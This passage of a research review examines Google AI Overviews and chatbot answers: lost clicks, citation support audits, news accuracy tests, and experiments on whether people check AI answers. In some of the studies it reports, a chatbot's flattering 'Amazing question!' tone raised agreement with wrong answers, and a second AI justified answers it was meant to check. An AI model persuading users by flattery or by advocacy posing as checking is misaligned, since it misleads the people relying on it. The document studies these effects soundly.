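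Some of the evidence for a recovery comes from Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026). Seer, a marketing agency, tracked 5.47 million search queries for 53 of its clients' brands. When a client's page appeared in the results alongside an AI Overview, people clicked it 3.2% of the time in January 2025 but 1.3% by December. The rate had risen to 2.4% by February 2026, although Seer had predicted that it would keep falling.

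Even after this recovery, the click rate with an Overview was 37% lower than the 3.8% rate without one. The recovery also happened in the same two months as Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which still found a drop of nearly 40%. So Overviews were still reducing clicks during the recovery, whatever caused it.

A click rate can fall even when the number of clicks does not. In Seer's data for October 2025, the rate for brands that an Overview cited fell by half, from 2.52% to 1.21%, but clicks stayed at about 400,000 because the brands appeared in the results twice as often. Seer also labelled each query by whether it had an Overview in the latest check and applied that label to all the earlier months, so some of the searches in its January 2025 figure may not have had an Overview at the time. Seer's clients are companies that pay for help with search, so they may not be typical of the sites that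 people would use to check a fact.

*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) bases its estimate on a website that opted out of those features to see what it would lose. It also reports a possible rise in clicks on the site's regular listings, which would make sense if some people who had been reaching the site through AI answers found it in the ordinary results instead.

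This is only one site, but even if its estimate is right, it doesn't conflict with the experiments. Opting out shows how many visits a site gains from AI links while search pages still have AI answers, not how many it would get if there were no AI answers at all. With made-up numbers, suppose a site used to get 100 visits a day and now gets 60, of which 13 come from AI links. AI features send it about 21% of its visits, but it has still lost 40 visits a day.

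Google's account is more optimistic. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, said that total organic clicks from Google Search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. Reid acknowledged that people may not click when they want a quick fact, such as the date of the next full moon, but argued that people search more with Overviews and see more links. Reid also said that traffic is moving between sites, towards forums, videos and first-hand accounts. Reid criticised outside reports of dramatic declines but gave no figures that anyone else could check.

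Total clicks can stay stable while clicks per search fall. Reid compared one year with the next, while Agarwal and Sen compared people with and without Overviews at the same time. If Overviews cut clicks per search by a fifth overall, as in the experiment, a rise of about 23% in searches would leave total clicks unchanged. The two-week experiment showed no sign that Overviews make people search more, but habits might take longer to change, and Google could also gain searches for other reasons.

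If Google answers more questions but sends out the same number of visits, each answer leads to fewer visits on average and gets less scrutiny. Publishers as a group might still be satisfied with a stable total number of visits.

Reid also said that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", visits from which people don't quickly return to the results. Agarwal and Sen looked for such a difference and found none. Sen acknowledged in Seufert's interview that Google might be measuring something they couldn't, such as purchases, or might see an effect among the small number of clicks from inside Overviews, where the experiment had too little data. Agarwal said in the same interview that Google must have run its own experiments, on far more people than a university team could recruit. Google could settle much of this by publishing them.

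### What clicks can't show

Even when the extension hid the Overviews, 54% of the affected searches ended without a visit to an outside website. The share was 72% when Overviews were shown, so three-quarters of those searches would probably have ended without a visit anyway. For Google searches overall, UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis of US searches in which as many as 68% ended without a visit to a public website in the first four months of 2026.

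Many of these searches ended without a click because the results page already gave the person what they needed, which search researchers call "good abandonment." Others ended because the person gave up. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) warns that neither a click nor the lack of one reliably shows whether a search succeeded. Someone who opens four pages may be checking carefully or failing to find the answer.

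Some people would have stayed on the results page even without an AI overview, so the overview doesn't stop them from checking sources. But it does change what they read there, which might otherwise have been a snippet copied from a source. Click figures don't capture this change, because the search counts as zero-click either way.

A bigger gap is that Agarwal and Sen (2026) didn't test what participants had learned or whether any of them ended up believing something false. The plan they registered when the experiment began, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, listed clicks, scrolling, time spent on pages, how quickly people left them, and a survey about the search experience. The people who didn't see Overviews opened more pages, but some of those pages may have been worse than the Overview they replaced.

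The satisfaction scores aren't a reliable measure of accuracy, because people have no reason to mark down an answer they don't know is wrong. For example, a lawn owner whose Overview recommended the wrong herbicide in January would have filled in the survey before the grass started growing and the mistake became visible.

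## How often are the answers wrong, and do their citations show it?

On a large scale, it is easier to measure whether the cited pages support an answer than whether the answer is true, because a checker can compare a sentence with a web page without knowing whether the sentence is true.

Xu and colleagues made that comparison for AI Overviews between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Each day they ran the searches that Google listed as trending in the US, across 19 topics, in a browser with no history. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an Overview. About half the searches were about sport, so the sample is closer to what was in the news than to what people usually look up.

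A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split the Overviews into single factual claims that each make sense alone. A short Overview about the 2026 NFL draft yielded 13 claims, including the city and the start time of each round. The model skipped advice and instructions, so in the lawn example it would have extracted a statement that a herbicide is safe for a certain grass, but not a recommendation to use it.

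The same model compared each claim with the text of the pages the Overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels. The table shows the results for 98,020 claims, with examples from the paper.

| What the cited pages contain | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited page states this. |
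| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m. A cited page gives that time, but for the 2025 ceremony. |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. One page dates it to 2023 and another to 2024. |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. A cited page explains that it loops around the Moon without entering orbit. |
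| Nothing on the point | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival. The cited pages name other sellers. |

The last three rows are the unsupported claims, which add up to 11% of the total. An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, AXS may well have had Coachella tickets.

Two people, one of them the paper's first author, checked both steps. In a sample of 100 Overviews, they found problems with only 24 of the 1,379 claims the model extracted, but the model missed another 273 facts, about one in six of the total. In the NFL example, it left out that ESPN would broadcast the draft. They also reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model's verdict was too favorable to the Overview.

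The 11% may still be too high. The researchers' software couldn't read social media posts and videos, which made up 14% of the cited links. If those posts and videos supported every unsupported claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to 5.3%. Some cited pages had also changed by the time the software read them. In the Climate category, which is largely weather searches, only 48% of claims had support, probably because Google had reported the forecast correctly and the page had since been updated.

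### Testing whether the answers are true

Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled to test AI systems. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times's April report, reports that the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

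Over the same months, Overviews became more accurate, but their citations got worse. In October, 37% of the correct answers were ungrounded, and by February, 56% were. Multiplying the grounded share by the accuracy rate gives the share of all answers that were both correct and fully backed by their links, which fell from about 54% to 40%.

Oumi counted an answer as correct if it got right the one fact the question asked for. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an Overview that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a baseball pitcher, but the wrong date of death. If the question was about Drago's age, that answer would count as correct. For grounding, Oumi tested every claim in the answer, including details the question hadn't asked for. The rise in ungrounded answers might therefore partly reflect longer answers, which contain more claims that could fail the test.

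Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Google's corrected version, SimpleQA Verified, keeps about a quarter of the questions, and that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. This is only partly reassuring, because three points would be a third of a 9% error rate.

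Google is probably right that most people ask easier questions than these, in which case the error rate in everyday use would be below 9%. The New York Times article also includes Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. 9% of Google's 5 trillion searches a year is about 50 million an hour, but many searches have no Overview, and few resemble SimpleQA questions. Google's objections do less to explain the change between October and February, because Oumi used the same benchmark both times.

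Other critics objected that Oumi had used AI to grade AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether answers were correct, and Oumi's own HallOumi++ judged whether the sources supported them. People at Oumi checked a small sample by hand and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 accurate Overviews. That is weak evidence that the grader is reliable, but the gap between 37% and 56% is much bigger than errors of that size could produce.

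### How can 11% and 56% both be right?

Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims lacked support, while Oumi found that 56% of correct answers lacked it. Most of the difference arises because Xu and colleagues counted individual claims and Oumi counted whole answers. The Overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample averaged about 13 claims. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, all 13 would be supported 22% of the time. The actual share of fully supported Overviews was 42%, because unsupported claims tended to cluster in the same answers. The other 58% had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%.

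| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending in the US | Difficult factual questions |
| Text compared with the answer | Full cited pages, except social media | Only the passages that the links pointed to |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Answers not fully supported | 58% | 56% of correct answers |
| Tested whether answers were true? | No | Yes |

The two teams disagree more about single claims, where Oumi's figure is three times as high. Oumi's standard was stricter. Google's links often lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared the answer with that passage alone, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page would fail Oumi's test but pass Xu and colleagues'. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have used text outside those passages. The questions also differed, and a fact about a minor historical figure may have fewer pages to support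 it than last night's basketball score.

In audits of other systems, too, the share of answers with an unsupported claim is higher than the share of claims that are unsupported. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of medical questions, with results validated by clinicians. Even for one of the best systems, about 30% of claims were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one.

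### What journalists found in answers about the news

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists rather than AI models judged the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged more than 3,000 answers, and the main results come from 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions.

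They found at least one significant issue in 45% of these answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Some answers had more than one of these problems. When asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis but also said that he had died on 21 April. ChatGPT also named Francis, and cited a Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

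Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. All four were about equally inaccurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of each assistant's answers.

The 20% is more than twice the error rate that Oumi found in Overviews, but the tests differ too much to show that assistants are less accurate. A SimpleQA question has one fixed answer, while the journalists asked about events that were still changing and about matters of judgement. Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

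The set-up may also have made sourcing look worse than it would in ordinary use. The journalists began each question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few people would do. They also work for organisations that want AI companies to treat their content differently. Still, many of the mistakes they describe are matters of fact. For instance, Perplexity reworded a union leader's comments about pay cuts in Birmingham and presented the rewording as a direct quotation.

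These results are now a year and a half old, and the assistants were already improving then. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37%, even though the earlier round used paid versions of three of the four products. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

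In a 2026 test, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The test used different questions, products and graders from the EBU study, so it can't show whether assistants have got better or worse since then, but they clearly still made serious mistakes about news in 2026.

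Some early tests of these products found much higher error rates. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether ChatGPT Search could identify the sources of quotations. Aral and colleagues report that it was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In a follow-up in March 2025, the Tow Center found that AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time, and that Grok was wrong 94% of the time. Companies have since replaced the models behind these products. Tracing a quotation is also a different task from answering a question, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary answers were wrong.

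### Do Overviews cite better sources than ordinary results?

Aral and colleagues found that Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary results do, while Xu and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different samples and methods.

Aral and colleagues took 11,372 searches from existing collections, including a widely used set of real Google questions. They ran the searches in 2024 and 2025, with the location set to as many as 243 countries, and looked up the linked sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets. Overviews linked to highly credible sites less often than ordinary results did. But Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only about a fifth of the sites. The researchers also merged its medium and low ratings, so an outlet with occasional lapses counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories.

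Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Links in Overviews averaged 0.73, and links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. Only 60% of the Overview links and 49% of the first-page links had scores.

The choice of rating service doesn't explain the disagreement, because Overviews also scored higher when Xu and colleagues switched to Media Bias/Fact Check. Social media probably explains more of it. In the study's sample of trending searches, half of the first-page links led to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 14% of the Overviews' links. When the researchers compared only sites that another rating list also covered, the gap almost vanished, with both groups averaging about 0.83. Overviews seem to have scored higher mainly because they cited fewer poorly rated sites.

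The comparison also depends on which ordinary results a person would have opened. The first link had an average credibility score of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the sources Overviews cited on the same searches. The averages were almost equal across the first five links, and Overviews scored higher only when results further down were included. Agarwal and Sen found that the first result loses the most clicks when an Overview appears. The lost visits are therefore often to pages slightly more credible than the ones the Overview cites, even though the Overview's sources are more credible on average than the full page of results.

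Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of an answer's sources was largely independent of how faithfully the answer reflected them, which would mean that better sources alone can't fix unsupported claims. In one example from the New York Times report, Google was asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The Overview said there was no record of it, even though Google linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him as a member.

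The results by topic suggest some connection between faithfulness and source quality, though. The five topics with the most faithful Overviews, led by health at 95% and politics at 94%, were all among the six with the best-rated sources. Shopping and technology were lower on both measures. That may be because Google takes more care over topics where mistakes are dangerous, choosing better sources and keeping closer to them.

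### Wrong compared with what?

An error rate of 9% is an improvement only if people would otherwise have been wrong more often. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone, and Google says that Overviews do better because they draw on search results. That is a reason to prefer an answer engine that searches over a chatbot that doesn't, but the comparison doesn't include ordinary web pages.

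Web pages contain mistakes too. When Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, one of its sources was a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986. ChatGPT misquoted Justin Trudeau as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". The Canadian journalist who spotted the error thought it probably came from news outlets that had paraphrased Trudeau loosely. If Google is right about SimpleQA, the answer key used to test Overviews also contains mistakes.

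A fair comparison would show one group of people Overviews and another group ordinary results, then test what each group believed. Oumi, the EBU, and Xu and colleagues didn't do this, so their audits can't show whether Overviews have increased the number of false beliefs. The audits do show that many mistakes remain to be caught.

Ordinary results may also make mistakes easier to notice, even if they contain just as many, because readers can see where sources disagree. Aral and colleagues measured how much the sentences in an Overview differed in meaning, and how much the extracts under ordinary links did. The Overviews were less varied on every topic, even after the researchers paraphrased both sets of text to remove differences in writing style. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since one coherent answer will stay closer to a single theme than ten extracts from ten websites. But a reader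 who sees only the Overview may not learn that the sources disagree.

### What could a reader find by clicking?

Mistakes that a cited page contradicts are the easiest to catch. Xu and colleagues' sample had about one such claim for every three Overviews. For example, a reader could learn from the cited page that Artemis II would not orbit the Moon. But they would have to open the right page, and the typical Overview cited eight. If only one page contains the contradiction, a reader who opens one at random has a 12.5% chance of choosing it. If 40% of those who choose it notice the problem, 5% of readers who open a source catch the mistake. This matches the earlier model's guess for *d*, but the 40% is also a guess.

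Claims that appear on none of the cited pages are more than twice as common, at nearly one per Overview, and much harder to identify. A reader can confirm a claim by finding it on one page, but has to read all eight to establish that it is missing. Finding out whether the claim is false then takes another search. Someone who reads only the passage that a link points to will find more claims that seem unsupported, as Oumi did, but some of them will be supported elsewhere on the cited pages.

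A reader who finds a mistake may struggle to show it to anyone else. When Xu and colleagues ran the same search on different days and got an Overview each time, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases. On average, about 16% of the pages cited on either day appeared on both. Many of these searches were about developing news, though, so the answers should have changed somewhat.

Readers can sometimes spot a wrong answer without clicking a link. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the Overview's answer was that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. Directly below it was a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding that death. The mistake was visible because Google still showed ordinary results below the answer, which AI Mode doesn't do.

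Opening a cited source can also make a reader more confident in a wrong answer. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a made-up hot dog eating championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. A day later, Google named him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating and cited the championship as evidence. Anyone who opened Germain's post to check the answer would have found that it supported the claim.

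## Do people check the answers, and does checking help?

Laboratory experiments give better evidence about checking than click counts do, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can record what people look at before they decide what to believe. A click count can't show why somebody opened a page or whether they compared it with anything.

*The Decision to Verify* comes closest to ordinary use. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer, with links, appeared on the same page as each question. Every participant got three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to questions at random. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened Google results without an AI summary, or use any other website or chatbot. Participants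 earned a small bonus for accuracy, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

### Some people always check and some never do

On all six questions, 82 of the 199 participants (41%) opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool. Another 63 (32%) never did. Only 54 checked some answers and not others. Search results pages counted, so even the regular checkers may sometimes have read only the extracts under the links.

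People were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened pages more often when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot, but they were poor judges of which questions were hard. Doubting the chatbot led people to reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and the doubters were slightly less accurate overall.

People who trusted chatbots opened far fewer outside pages. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

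Participants rarely used the chatbot's own links. They opened an average of 1.7 non-AI pages per question, and only about 1% of those were pages the chatbot had linked to, or about 20 visits across 1,194 answers. Chapekis and colleagues also found that people rarely click on cited links. People who wanted to check an answer started a new search instead. The experiment made this easy by putting a search button under the chatbot, but the results suggest that clicks on cited links are a poor measure of how much people check.

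Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. Hovering over a reference often brings up a preview, but even ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, reached only about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots whose references the researchers had rated poorly. Twelve students are too few to compare nine products reliably. Still, these students were asked to judge accuracy, and people who just want an answer have less reason to look at the references.

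The participants in *The Decision to Verify* probably also checked more than most people do. They could earn a bonus and knew that the extension was recording them, and most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install it. Reported rates of checking are even higher in surveys. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found that three-quarters of those who answered the question said they check at least sometimes.

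Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference between people who trusted AI and people who didn't, so there is no sign that only the trusting users have stopped visiting sources. This matters because, if some people always check answers and others never do, losing only the clicks of those who never check would do little harm.

### What checking achieved

The statistical model in *The Decision to Verify* implies that a typical participant using the plainer of the study's two chatbots answered a typical question correctly about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and about 23% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so a typical participant did no better than chance when the chatbot was wrong, even though most participants had looked something up at least once.

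Opening more web pages made no detectable difference to accuracy. Consulting another AI system, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, was associated with higher accuracy. The researchers suggest it as an alternative way to check, but their follow-up analysis weakens that advice. People who generally consulted more AI tools than others were more accurate, but individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools than usual. If a second AI had been correcting people's mistakes, accuracy should have been higher on the questions where they used it. The people who consulted several AI tools may just have been more careful or skilled.

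This comparison could also hide a benefit if people turned to a second AI mainly on the questions they found hardest. But using other AI tools was clearly linked to accuracy only when the first chatbot was right. That would make sense if a second AI reassured people about right answers more than it exposed wrong ones.

Web search did poorly partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study and Asian elephants in a 2006 one, but the elephant study became better known, and several sources call it the first. Someone who looked up the chatbot's wrong answer, elephants, could easily find a page that supported it. Searching would probably help more with ordinary questions.

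Skill seems to matter as well as effort. Participants who were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" checked no more often than others but were more often right when the chatbot was wrong.

The chatbot's tone also had an effect. Half the participants got a warm version that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. A typical participant agreed with a wrong answer an estimated 53% of the time if the chatbot was warm and 35% if it was neutral. A friendly tone may make people agree more in general, since the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large. But that effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the effect on wrong answers met it, so the researchers conclude that warmth matters when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth didn't clearly reduce accuracy, perhaps because many people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer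 chose another wrong one. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions.

Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on medical questions, by Kim and colleagues, that included a group without AI. People who had an AI answer looked things up less than people without AI. Searching made them less likely to agree blindly with the AI and improved their accuracy, but the AI group as a whole still did worse than the group without AI.

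Checking worked much better in an experiment where each question had one source that settled it. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant about them. For some of the people with the assistant, it gave helpful answers for two rounds and then plausible but wrong ones in the third.

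Among people who answered without watching the relevant part of the video, the deceptive assistant cut accuracy by 29 points for videos under a minute long and by about 33 points for longer ones, leaving only around 20% of their answers right. People who had watched the relevant part lost only 9 points on short videos and 5 on long ones, where they were still right about 81% of the time. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether people had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none.

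People who chose to watch the video may have been more careful to begin with, but the video contained the answer, which is enough to explain most of the difference. The guess used in the earlier model, that 5% of people who open a source notice the mistake, looks very low beside these results. But it has to cover readers who open the wrong page or are looking for something else, whereas these viewers had seen the exact passage that mattered.

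Few people used the video to check the assistant. With short videos, they asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of questions when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. So a few people noticed that something was wrong, unlike in *The Decision to Verify*, where wrong answers prompted no extra searching. But a larger number stopped watching as the experiment went on, and the share who relied on the assistant alone rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones between the first and third rounds.

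Skipping the relevant part was a sensible choice for most of the experiment. Without AI, people who skipped it were 30 to 37 points less accurate than people who watched it. With the helpful assistant, they were only 5 to 8 points less accurate, and they finished sooner. The experiment shows how people treat a wrong answer from a system that has been reliable so far, which is how most users would encounter one. It can't show how many mistakes people accept in everyday use, because the deceptive assistant gave wrong answers more than 90% of the time, far more often than answer engines do.

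### When a search backs up the mistake

Media-literacy courses often tell people to search online when a story looks doubtful. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments with popular news articles. Six professional fact-checkers judged which articles were true and which were false or misleading.

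Encouraging people to search made them more likely to believe the false articles. The increase was between 5.7 and 7.1 percentage points in the first four experiments and 10.7 points in the fifth, where the researchers could confirm that people had searched. One experiment used articles three to six months old, to give fact-checks time to appear, and the effect was about the same. In another, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to false.

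The fifth experiment also recorded what Google showed people. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable news sites, but not detectably among those whose results were in the better half for quality. The researchers didn't control which results people got, so this doesn't prove that the bad results changed their minds, but the search terms suggest how they could have. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those with the full phrase did. Reliable outlets don't use that phrase, so searches for it tend to bring up the unreliable sites that do.

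Searching also raised belief in true articles. In the first and fifth experiments, the rise was larger for true articles than for false ones (7.2 points against 5.7, and 15 against 10.7). In the other three, it was larger for false articles. Overall, searching seems to have made people more willing to believe whatever they had read, without reliably helping them tell true articles from false ones.

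The later paper *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) puts more of the blame on how people search. Elsweiler and colleagues reanalysed 765 of the searches about misleading articles, using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites for reliability. The search results had an average score of 87 when participants then identified the article as false and 83 when they didn't. That gap is small compared with how much the scores varied, but it is in the same direction as the result for headline searches.

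*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023) reports the opposite effect. Its 104 participants watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched online, after which the credibility score they gave the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The low first score suggests they were sceptical from the start. People who already doubt a claim may look for evidence against it, while people who half believe it may search using the claim's wording and find pages that repeat it.

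Someone who checks an AI answer by pasting a sentence from it into a search box could run into the same trouble, depending on where the mistake came from. False news stories often have a network of websites repeating them. If an answer engine drops a condition from a gardening page, there may be no website with the same mistake, so a search is more likely to bring up something that contradicts the answer. But if the answer engine took the mistake from a bad page, as it did with Germain's hot dog championship, a search may lead back to that page.

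### Do aids to checking work?

Answer engines could help by putting the evidence next to the answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 AI answers taken from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation by a second AI.

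| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

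The two calculated rows are based on the accuracy and acceptance figures and assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They show that overall accuracy is misleading because it can hide missed mistakes. The three groups didn't differ clearly in overall accuracy, but people with the AI explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. Accepting nearly all the right answers kept their overall accuracy up. If fewer than 30% of the answers were wrong, accepting almost everything would give even higher overall accuracy, and the missed mistakes would be even easier to overlook.

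Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants had barely opened the evidence, so these misses came from people who had checked. The explanations raised participants' trust in the AI that had produced the answers, but participants didn't trust the explanations themselves any more than the passages or the full article. Confidence was about the same in all three groups.

The result is partly due to how the researchers produced the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. Although it sometimes objected, it was closer to an advocate than a checker. A second AI told to look for mistakes might do better.

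Of the three aids, retrieved passages seem best for checking short factual answers, since they saved about 13 seconds per answer and people still caught most of the mistakes. For summaries and lists, people were most accurate with the full article, although its lead over the passages was small enough to be due to chance. Both short aids can leave out something the reader needs.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found a similar pattern across 18 studies. They were interested in the chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer under their own names. They separate doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only six looked at checking.

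In one of them, by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But Møller and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and Aral in which links made people trust AI search more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Both findings can be true if links help the people who open them and only reassure everyone else. Since so few people open them, reassurance may be the more common effect in everyday use.

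General warnings do little. In a trial with medical students, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues tested three measures on 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the AI was unsure about, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in some cases, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and some people became more confident after bad decisions. Telling people where a system tends to fail is more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people spot errors in three tasks. An answer engine could, for example, display a warning that it often gets doses wrong, if its makers had measured this.

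People might be less likely to check a chatbot's answers when it carries a familiar name, though Blanchard and colleagues note that there is little research on this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. A customer has little reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

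Better answers don't remove the problem either. In a trial with 1,298 members of the public, AI models working alone identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of test cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from how people and models interact, which testing a model alone would not reveal.

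### How many of the missing clicks were checks?

People open a page to check an answer, to learn more than the answer gives them, or to do something, such as buy a mower or book an appointment. The field experiments recorded clicks without asking people why they made them, so the share of clicks made for each reason is unknown. Visits to buy or book something don't seem to have fallen, since Agarwal and Sen detected a loss of clicks only when people wanted to find something out.

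Learning is harder to separate from checking, especially in the field experiment. When the extension hid the AI Overview, people had no AI answer to check. They probably made most of their extra visits to get an answer, so the clicks lost when the Overview is shown are mainly lost reading. Some of that reading would have shown people that two sources disagreed, or that a simple answer had conditions. Only the clicks that remain can be checks of the AI answer itself.

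People can read less without knowing less. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people choosing the best of several options visited fewer websites with ChatGPT than with Google, but chose just as well. Møller and colleagues cite two studies in which people learned about as much about politics from chatbots as from Google Search. These results concern what each user learned, but a user can learn a lot without catching a mistake that would have misled someone else.

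A rough calculation suggests how many mistakes people miss because Overviews reduce visits to other sites. Take 1,000 searches with an AI Overview, and suppose that 90 of the Overviews are wrong. Oumi found this 9% error rate on difficult questions, so the true number is probably lower. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews removed every outside visit from about 180 searches in 1,000. Nobody knows how many of those searches would have included a careful comparison, but 10% and 50% seem like reasonable limits. If people check wrong answers no more often than right ones, as in *The Decision to Verify*, the lost visits would have included checks on between two and eight wrong answers. Participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment caught between 41% and 81% of the wrong answers they checked, depending on the aid they had. At those rates, searchers would have caught between one and seven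 of the 90 mistakes if they had made those visits.

Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the 90 mistakes, so most would have got past readers anyway. That figure also depends on readers at home being as thorough as people paid to judge every answer. If 1% of the people who notice a mistake report it, as in the earlier model, the missing clicks mean one fewer report for every 15,000 to 150,000 searches.

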